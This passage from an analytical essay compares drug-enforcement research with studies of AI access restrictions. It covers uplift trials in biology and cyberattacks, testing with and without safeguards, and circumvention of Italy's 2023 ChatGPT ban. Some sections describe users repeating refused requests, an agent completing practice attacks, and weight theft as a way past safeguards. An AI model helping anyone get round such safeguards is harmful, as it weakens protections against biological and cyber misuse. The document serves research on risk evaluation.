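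Donohue and colleagues obtained newer data from Miron and his co-author Angela Dills and reran the analysis. The table shows results from the regressions with a time trend and the age controls. The standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty. An estimate less than about twice its standard error is usually considered too uncertain to rule out zero.

| Analysis | Years | Coefficient on the index | Standard error |
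|---|---|---|---|
| Miron's original | 1900–1995 | 90.1 | about 29 |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1900–1995 | 71.4 | 33.0 |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1900–2004 | 60.4 | 32.1 |
| The same, with corrected homicide figures before 1933 | 1900–2004 | 42.4 | 29.5 |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1933–2004 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| Donohue and colleagues | 1966–2004 | 94.4 | 43.3 |

The first two rows cover the same years, but their results differ because Donohue and colleagues had to reconstruct Miron's method, which he had not fully described. They also used a different correction for the similarity between each year's homicide rate and the previous year's. When they added the years after 1995, the result became statistically insignificant. From the early 1990s, federal drug spending per person kept rising while homicide fell steadily, the opposite of what Miron's theory predicts.

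The coefficient fell only from 71.4 to 60.4, a small change compared with either standard error. Values from just below zero to about 123 are reasonably consistent with the longer series, a range that includes both Miron's 90.1 and no effect at all. Without the time trend, the coefficient is almost the same (59.0), but its standard error falls to 27.1 and the result is significant again. Even a century of data from a single country is too short a series to measure the effect with any precision. Donohue and colleagues say that their results do not "fatally undermine" the theory but further weaken evidence that was already speculative.

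The last row comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because the main drugs were illegal throughout those years. It also has the largest coefficient in the reanalysis. But its regression estimates the effects of nine variables from only 39 yearly observations, and it implies that homicide falls when people aged 15 to 24 replace children under five in the population. Young adults commit far more violence than small children, so this result is a reason to doubt the estimate for enforcement too.

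None of these regressions accounts for the possibility that governments spend more on enforcement because violence is rising. Donohue and colleagues also left out Miron's control for gun availability, so their update doesn't test his claim that guns don't explain the result.

### Homicide across countries

Miron addressed guns more directly in *Violence, Guns, and Drugs* (2001), which compared homicide rates with drug enforcement and gun control policy in a broad range of countries, using data from the mid-1990s. He argued that differences in drug enforcement better explained why some countries were more violent than others. He considered the evidence weak for the common view that gun control or gun ownership explains these differences.

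Miron argued that drug enforcement could confound comparisons of guns and homicide between countries. The United States has many guns, and its homicide rate in 2001 was more than four times the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also enforces drug laws much harder than Western Europe does. Researchers who ignore drug policy might therefore mistake deaths caused by drug enforcement for an effect of guns. Miron concluded that drug enforcement could account for some of the apparent effect of guns, which is a weaker claim than that guns have no effect.

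He measured enforcement here by the quantity of illegal drugs that the authorities seized, and countries with more seizures had more homicide. But seizures depend on the quantity of drugs passing through a country as well as on how hard the police look for them. A country on a major smuggling route could have both large seizures and many killings even if its police made no more effort than police elsewhere.

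Miron acknowledges that violence may also lead governments to enforce drug laws harder, but argues that much of the enforcement in Latin America results from American pressure rather than local homicide. This helps with reverse causation, but smuggling routes could still explain both the violence and the enforcement, because the United States has most reason to press the countries that its drugs come from or pass through.

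Some countries also have high homicide rates without being major drug producers. Russia's rate, for example, was about 30 per 100,000 in 2001. Miron attributes such cases to weak courts and poorly defined property rights, which leave even people in legal businesses without a peaceful way to settle disputes. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test with homicide rates, because either strict drug enforcement or a weak legal system could explain a high rate.

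### Guns and drug enforcement in the same analysis

Dills, Miron and Summers (2008), in *What Do Economists Know About Crime?*, compared the two explanations using American data. They first plotted the number of handguns against violent crime from 1946 to 2006. Handgun numbers kept growing, yet crime fell several times, most sharply after 1990. They considered it implausible that guns themselves were a major cause of crime, although they didn't rule out some effect.

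Federal drug spending also rose while homicide fell after 1990, so if the fall in crime is evidence that guns have little effect on crime, it is equally evidence that drug enforcement has little effect. Either could still have increased crime if something else reduced it by more.

Dills and colleagues then put both variables into regressions for 1961–2004, along with eleven others such as policing, incarceration and past exposure to lead. Guns and drug enforcement both had a significant positive relationship with the murder rate based on police reports, but neither did with the homicide rate based on death records. The two counts measure nearly the same thing, although the death records include the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the police figures don't. Neither result supports the claim that drug enforcement affects the number of killings and guns don't.

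Dills and colleagues' regressions over longer periods found a significant relationship between drug enforcement and homicide, but these left out the number of guns. Their estimate for 1932–2005 was significant, whereas Donohue and colleagues' estimate for almost the same years was not, so the choice of controls and method also affects the result. Dills and colleagues admit that their regressions are "not well-identified", which means the data can't show whether a relationship is causal. They call their evidence for the drug-enforcement theory suggestive.

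The number of guns also doesn't show who has them. A collector's tenth handgun adds as much to the total as a violent person's first.

### Narrower comparisons

Comparing places with the same laws can help separate the effects of enforcement from those of the law. Miron describes a study of Florida in 1989 by Rasmussen, Benson and Sollars, which found more violent crime in places with more drug arrests. Violent crime was also higher in places whose neighbours had more drug arrests, perhaps because the policing disrupted drug markets there too. State law can't explain these differences, since it was the same in all these places. However, police may make more drug arrests where crime is already high, and neighbouring towns may have high crime for the same reasons.

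Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose who faces stricter enforcement. Donohue and colleagues describe one that Hawken and Kleiman ran with probationers in Honolulu. Participants in one programme knew that a violation would quickly lead to a short stay in jail. They were 55% less likely than other probationers to be arrested for a new crime and 72% less likely to test positive for drugs. The rules against drug use were the same for everyone, so these differences are much closer to an effect of enforcement than anything in the national data.

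The result is also the opposite of Miron's, but both can be true. The Honolulu programme changed how certain and quick punishment was for people already under supervision, without disrupting a market. Miron's theory is mainly about what happens among sellers when the authorities arrest some of them. More enforcement can therefore reduce or increase crime, depending on what the authorities do and to whom.

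Di Tella and Schargrodsky, whom Dills and colleagues cite, studied what happened after a terrorist attack led a government to move its police, a change in enforcement that wasn't a response to ordinary crime. A comparable study of gun possession would need some people to gain or lose guns for reasons unrelated to violence. The national handgun total doesn't isolate such changes, so it can't settle how much harm possession causes.

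### What applies to AI

The drug studies show that results depend heavily on how researchers measure enforcement. The number of accounts an AI provider bans has the same fault as the quantity of drugs seized. The hours staff spend on reviews, or the share of accounts they check, would be better measures, but they would still be incomplete if researchers counted only one provider, just as Miron's index was incomplete without state spending.

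Researchers should also repeat an analysis with different start and end dates and with more than one measure of harm. Adding nine years of data changed a conclusion based on nearly a century of data, and AI capabilities change much faster than drug markets. An estimate from the first six months of a restriction may not hold for the next six, especially if a rival model appears.

Miron's point about exceptions probably also applies to AI. Vetted access is a legal exception for people such as security researchers. If a provider makes it too hard to qualify, some of these people may turn to models that nobody monitors, much as patients whose doctors could no longer prescribe opiates had to buy from dealers.

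His explanation of violence mostly does not apply to AI. Drug dealers fight over debts, street corners and regular customers. Someone who resells access to an AI model may cheat a buyer who can't complain to the police, but the two may never meet, and resellers have no territory to fight over. A buyer who has a copy of an open-weight model no longer needs a supplier. Homicide studies therefore give no estimate of how much harm an AI restriction or its enforcement might cause.

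Supply also works differently for drugs and AI models. When police seize a shipment of cocaine, there is less to sell until someone replaces it, and the price may rise, but deleting one copy of a model's weights leaves every other copy as useful as before. A hosted model is closer to a drug with a single manufacturer, because the provider can cut off everyone at once. Cocaine has no such manufacturer, so the drug studies offer little evidence about what happens when one stops supplying.

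## What access to a model adds to a person's ability to do harm

To measure what an AI model adds, researchers can give it to a random half of their volunteers and set everyone the same task. The difference in performance between the halves is the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do the task with the model than with the other means they have. Researchers can't randomly assign access to guns or cocaine, so they have had to study those using national totals and occasional natural experiments created by policy changes.

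Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of success once they try to do harm. It is one part of the effect of possession. The term implies that the model helps, but the evidence doesn't always show an improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. A model that gives confident wrong answers could lower a person's chance of success.

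### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose ability they want to measure, because they can learn little about trained virologists from a trial with students. They then assign recruits to groups at random. This makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a later difference between them comes from the model or from chance.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the comparison group the ordinary tools that a real attacker would have, such as search engines and online videos. Without them, people would do unrealistically badly, which would exaggerate how much the model helps. The paper also recommends testing the model alone on the task. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its answers.

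Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless stand-in task. The stand-in should require the same skills as the dangerous task, but researchers can't fully check that it does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first testing whether success at the stand-in predicts success at similar harmless tasks.

Researchers also choose the outcome measure before the trial starts, so that they can't later pick the most striking one. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. But a ratio of 5 can mean that the success rate rose from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and the second rise adds far more successful attempts. The ratio is infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model makes something newly possible, but in a small trial it could come from one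 lucky participant who had the model.

The analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who dropped out or hardly used the model, because those who drop out are seldom a random sample. If a chatbot encouraged weaker participants to stay, looking only at those who finished would mean comparing a chatbot group of mixed ability with a control group of the most able.

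### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

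All participants received four hours of training in using chatbots and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Hong and colleagues modelled the five tasks on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that the five together didn't produce anything dangerous. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

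The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the first pair of figures is safer to rely on.

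People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

The result seems to have been weak partly because novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

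The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, which left them little room to change it afterwards.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and if two more in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. The table shows success in the AI group divided by success in the internet group, so 1 means no difference.

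| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" task, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The widely quoted figure of a 1.4-fold uplift comes from the last row. The interval around it runs from a quarter less success with AI to more than two and a half times as much. The combined model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all with such a task. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

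The trial was designed to detect a rise in completion from about 19% to 40%, but the core tasks were much harder than expected. Only 6.6% of attempts without AI succeeded, and doubling the odds of success would raise that to about 12%. A trial of this size would detect such an increase only 36% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold uplift, and then check whether the data exclude it. By that standard, the trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, since every interval in the table ends well below 5. It does not rule out a doubling.

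Before the trial's results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, said that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat in response to the results. He also warned that such trials may underestimate what AI can do, because many people are slow to learn to use it well.

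### Tasks done at a computer

Novices gained much more in a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks lasting up to 13 hours. The 57 participants were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates such trials.

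The two results are compatible because answering a hard question about an experiment is a different skill from carrying one out. The computer study also shows why it helps to test the model alone. Novices with AI beat experts on several tests, but the models alone often beat the novices with AI, apparently because some participants made the models' answers worse.

In cybersecurity the whole task happens on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results of a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, half of them using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

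Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks provided little evidence about uplift.

The same team retried the challenges with newer models in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. With models publicly available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of cybersecurity and stepped in only when a process hung.

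Researchers ran this demonstration without a comparison group, and nobody was defending the target systems. It still makes the randomised trial a less reliable guide to the present. A chatbot relies on a person who may misunderstand its advice, whereas an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions) can do most of the job itself. Laboratory work still needs a person to do it by hand, so the biology trial may go out of date more slowly.

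Trials have trouble keeping up with new models. METR notes that developers released four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so testing another model alongside would have been cheap. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, but only for releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model after a worrying result. This excludes open-weight models.

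No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. The main human trials with such models are small, and Anthropic ran them with scientists. In one that Anthropic reported in April, biologists with doctorates wrote a plan for a difficult but published laboratory procedure. Graders counted up to 18 critical errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and their plans were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet.

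None of the plans was complete. With four fatal errors left, a plan is still useless to anyone who can't find and correct them.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic similarly described uplift as help that malicious actors couldn't have got from other sources. Estimates of marginal risk can change a great deal depending on what counts as another source.

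In an earlier account of its biology trials, Anthropic argued that using a model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. That choice was reasonable when few free models were any good at biology, but for many people in late 2026, the easiest alternative is another chatbot.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 attempts at some attack succeed with the internet alone, 16 with a freely available open-weight model, and 20 with a restricted model. A trial comparing the restricted model with the internet alone would show 10 extra successes. But if people denied the restricted model use the open-weight model instead, the restriction prevents only 4 successes. Evaluators who leave freely available models out of the comparison would overstate the restriction's benefit by a factor of 2.5.

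The laboratory trial didn't measure the smaller effect of having one company's model when others are available. Participants in its AI group could use models from three companies, so the trial measured the effect of having any AI compared with none. Losing access to one company's model might have made almost no difference to them.

In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, another ten biologists used Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale. They made 6.6 critical errors on average, 2.3 more than the Mythos Preview group. This comparison is more useful than the one with the internet for judging Project Glasswing, which kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it is very uncertain. In an earlier trial, under slightly different conditions, a group using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors on average, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group.

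An old, fixed baseline can also be useful because it shows how much danger AI has added over the years. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If developers compared each new model only with the last one, ten successive models could each raise someone's chance of success by 20% relative to the one before. Each increase would look modest, but together they would multiply the chance by about six. Estimating what restricting a particular model would achieve now still requires a comparison with current tools.

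The current baseline also depends on who is deciding. A single developer cannot restrict its rivals' models, so it has to include them in the baseline. A government could restrict all the hosted models in its country, so it should compare against what would remain, mainly open-weight models and foreign services. Both baselines will change as open-weight models improve.

### Testing with and without safeguards

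A model's safeguards are an access restriction, so testing a model with its safeguards in place measures the capability and the restriction together. In the RAND trial, half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The small uplift may therefore reflect weak models, effective refusals or both.

Tests of a model "without safeguards" can remove different safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers, but a model can also refuse because of its training, and in OpenAI's Daybreak figures trained refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking. Anthropic's human trials of Mythos Preview used a "helpful-only" version, which also lacked the training to refuse harmful requests.

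Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both kinds of test. The one without safeguards approximates what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting round the refusals. The one with safeguards shows what an ordinary account provides, but it gives only a minimum for the possible harm, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. The two results together point to different decisions:

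| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a hosted model with suitable restrictions |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

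Testing only the finished product could not distinguish the first row from the third, although publishing the weights would be reckless in the third.

Researchers could also test the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions in one randomised trial, along with a group that has neither. If 10% succeeded without the model, 12% with the safeguarded version and 20% with the unsafeguarded one, the safeguards would have removed 8 of the 10 percentage points of uplift. This would directly estimate how much one kind of access restriction changes people's chance of success, at least for people who try no harder than these volunteers to get past a refusal.

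### Well-resourced teams

In June 2026 Anthropic gave a more alarming assessment than the novice trials would suggest, saying that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. The company judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts such a team would need, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, though it said it was hard to be sure.

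The trials behind this evidence were very small. In one on chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In another exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how big that advantage would have been without it.

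The June assessment and the laboratory trial may both be right, since they describe different people using models about a year apart. In the chemistry exercises, Mythos 5 helped people with more expertise more, which fits the difficulty novices had in recognising wrong advice. Testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one suspected that people miss errors outside their own field. A trial that gave the same tasks to novices and experts could help settle which group benefits more.

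The people who gain most from a model may be the hardest for access restrictions to exclude. A filter or an identity check may stop a student with a stolen account. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights, but didn't think such states were making this a priority. In September, Anthropic reached the same overall judgement about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

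### From ability to harm

Even a perfect uplift trial gives only part of the effect of possession. In a simple case, the number of successful attacks that a restriction prevents is

N × k × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of would-be attackers who lose the model, k is how many attempts each makes, p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, and p₀ is the chance with whatever they use instead. In the earlier example, p₁ − p₀ was 4 percentage points. With 50 attackers who each make one attempt, the restriction would prevent 2 attacks, and with 500 it would prevent 20. Multiplying by the average damage per attack would turn this into harm.

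A trial can estimate p₁, and it can estimate p₀ if the researchers guess correctly what people would use instead. It can't estimate N, because volunteers are paid to attempt a task that someone else has chosen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) therefore models attacks without AI using threat reports, past cases and expert review, then uses test scores and expert judgement to estimate how AI changes each factor.

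Access to a model may also change N, the number of attackers. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, perhaps partly because early success encouraged them to continue. Outside a trial, the same encouragement might lead some people to carry out attacks they would otherwise have given up on.

Forecasters expect risk to rise more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. This is an opinion, and no trial could test it directly, partly because such outbreaks are so rare.

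Trials also provide little evidence of how many people would evade a restriction, because the researchers try to prevent evasion. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and forbade the internet group to use AI at home. Even so, 4 of the group's 76 members admitted occasionally using AI tools to help with the study.

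## What happened to use when AI services were blocked

A provider or government that blocks a service across a country has less control over users than researchers have in a trial, because people keep their own computers and can make their connections appear to come from abroad. How many people lose the capability depends on how many do this.

Several studies measured how people responded to blocks on ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The studies covered ordinary users, specifically programmers and scientists, and none looked at harmful use. The models of that time were also far weaker than those of 2026.

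### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled the service for users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was useful to researchers because it began suddenly and covered everyone in the country. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, point out that people who choose to take up a new tool may differ from others in skill or motivation, which makes it hard to isolate the tool's effect. The ban avoids this problem because people in Italy didn't choose to lose ChatGPT. It also avoids the problem of enforcement that responds to misuse, because the authority wasn't reacting to anything Italian programmers had done.

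Only OpenAI had records of who was using ChatGPT, so outside researchers studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub publicly records the time of each action on open projects. If programmers relied on ChatGPT, losing it should have changed their output.

### Difference-in-differences

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Their preferred measure of output was releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% made a release on an average day.

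A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the ban anything else that changed that week, such as people winding down before Easter. Difference-in-differences removes the changes that Italy shared with other countries. The researcher takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change over the same days in countries without a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the Monday and Tuesday after the ban began with the Monday and Tuesday of the week before:

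| Users with an organisation | Change in the share making a release each day |
|---|---|
| Italy | −1.0 percentage points |
| Austria and France | +0.2 percentage points |
| Difference | −1.2 percentage points |

A fall of 1.2 points from 2.4% means that releases halved.

The method assumes that, without the ban, Italy would have changed by the same amount as the other countries. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether Italy and the other countries followed similar trends before the ban. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on something the ban shouldn't affect. Kreitmeir and Raschky did this with GitHub actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found almost no change.

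The estimate is still very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.5 points, so the data are consistent with a fall of anything from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined four measures of output in two groups of users, and only one of these eight comparisons was statistically significant. The effect appeared only among users who listed an organisation, and it disappeared over the next three working days.

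Kreitmeir and Raschky think that output fell because people spent working time looking for a way round the ban, and recovered once they had found one. If so, most of these people lost ChatGPT only briefly. The GitHub data are also consistent with programmers learning to manage without it.

### Synthetic control

Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore looked for signs that people were getting around the block. They collected daily figures on Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) and on the number of Tor users in 25 European Union countries. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so websites detect that computer's location instead of the user's. Tor is a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers.

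When only one country has a ban and there are many possible comparisons, the choice of comparison can determine the result. Synthetic control bases this choice on data from before the ban. In the simplest version, the researcher finds a weighted mix of other countries that closely matched Italy before the ban, and uses this mix to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

For example, suppose a mix of 60% Spain and 40% France matched Italy's Tor use for several weeks before the ban. If Spain has 100 users per million people after the ban and France has 120, the mix predicts 108 for Italy. If Italy has 118, the estimated effect of the ban is 10 users per million. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more elaborate version, which estimates how strongly each country responds to influences they all share and uses those estimates to predict Italy's figures.

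On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where 100 is a country's busiest day in the period. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points over the working week. These figures are relative, so they don't measure how many people searched.

The number of people using standard Tor connections hardly changed. The number using bridges, which are unlisted entry points to Tor, was about 9% higher than predicted over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to avoid being turned away by ChatGPT. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides Tor from the user's internet provider but not from the website, which still receives the connection from the computer at the far end of the network. The VPN searches are easier to connect with the ban.

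Neither measure counts people who got back into ChatGPT. Some people may have searched for a VPN and given up, and others already had one and didn't need to search. The jump on the first working day is still good evidence that Italians tried to get round the ban.

### Larger studies of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured whether a user produced any output, such as new code, on a given day. It also divided users by experience instead of by whether they listed an organisation.

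Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on output, but users became about a third less likely to close an issue (mark a reported problem as resolved). Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with errors they couldn't easily recognise.

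Part of this improvement may be a rebound from an unusually poor week just before the ban. In a placebo test on that week, the rate at which project owners accepted changes from less experienced Italians fell by about half as much as it later rose.

Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 users from eight weeks before Italy's ban to four weeks after it ended, matching Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. This total fell by 6.4% during the ban, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and returned to its earlier level afterwards. It fell most, by 15%, among the newest quarter of users.

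| Study | Users | Compared with | Time studied after the ban began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | Five working days | Releases halved for two days among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No overall effect on output; less experienced users produced more |
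| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks, four of them under the ban | Output fell 6.4% during the ban, most among new users |

The two larger studies disagree about whether inexperienced programmers did better or worse without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the full effect, but they found an 8.7% fall in output in the first week of the ban alone. The length of the study therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, and the comparison countries, measures of output and statistical adjustments probably matter too.

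Kreitmeir and Raschky's main result also depends on one of these adjustments, which allows Italy and the other countries to have different trends over the eight days. Without it, Italian output rises significantly after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues have the advantage of eight weeks of earlier data, in which Italy and the comparison countries showed no significant differences in trend. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the month as a whole, but the conflicting results suggest that the effect was small compared with ordinary changes in programmers' output.

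The studies also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Bonabi and colleagues say that both launched in Europe later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, which would mean that Italians had almost no other general chatbot.

GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Some switching would produce this pattern, but the difference is well within the margin of error and could be due to chance.

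### How circumvention dilutes an estimate

Suppose that losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 20%, and that 60% of programmers get round the block at no cost to their work. Out of every 100 programmers, 60 carry on as before and 40 produce 20% less. Average output falls by 0.4 × 20% = 8%. In general,

measured fall = (1 − c) × d

where c is the share of users who get round the block and d is the fall in output among those who lose access.

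The 8% figure correctly describes the block's effect on output, but it would seriously underestimate how much ChatGPT contributes to a programmer's work, because most of the people included in the average still had access to ChatGPT.

The formula also shows why studies of output can't establish how far a block reduced use. A measured fall of 8% could mean that 60% of users got round the block and the rest lost a fifth of their output, that nobody got round it and users lost 8% on average, or that 84% got round it and the rest lost half. Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% has the same ambiguity. It also understates the loss among ChatGPT users, because it includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT and so lost no output from the block.

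Bonabi and colleagues also estimated the effect for the first week alone, to check whether evasion had diluted the four-week estimate. They reasoned that few people would have started using a VPN so soon, so the first-week estimate should be closer to the effect of actually losing access. The fall was 8.7% in the first week, compared with 6.4% over all four weeks. If nobody evaded the ban in the first week and evasion explains the whole difference, evasion reduced the four-week effect by about a quarter.

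Neither assumption is safe. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that VPN searches rose most on the first working day, and installing a VPN can take only a few minutes. The weekly estimates also don't show the effect wearing off steadily. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% lower in the second, less than 1% lower in the third and 7% lower in the fourth.

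Even a researcher who knew c couldn't always work out the average effect of losing access. Suppose the people who benefit most from ChatGPT are also the most likely to get round the block. The 60% who get round it would lose 30% of their output without ChatGPT, and the other 40% would lose 5%. The measured fall is 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Dividing by 0.4 gives 5%, which is correct for those who lost access, but the average loss would be 20% if nobody got round the block.

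Kreitmeir and Raschky call their results a lower bound because some people got round the block. This holds only if getting round it takes little time or effort. If people lose a morning's work setting up a VPN, their output falls even though they soon have ChatGPT back, and a study of the first few days could overstate the effect of losing it.

### Scientists in countries that OpenAI did not serve

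Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, measured ChatGPT use more directly in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it, including China, Russia and Iran. Creating an account required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. China's government also told its technology companies not to offer the service.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish them. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. It averages the probabilities of ChatGPT use given by four standard methods and flags an abstract if the average is above 50%.

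They tested the classifier on three sets of abstracts it hadn't seen in training. The first came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, preprint servers where scientists post biology and medicine papers before formal publication. The second came from arXiv, a preprint server mainly for computing, mathematics and physics. The third came from 70 journal papers whose authors had declared that they used AI, and 70 older papers from the same journals.

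| Test set | Unassisted abstracts wrongly flagged | Assisted abstracts missed |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| arXiv | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Journal papers | 1.5% | 1.5% |

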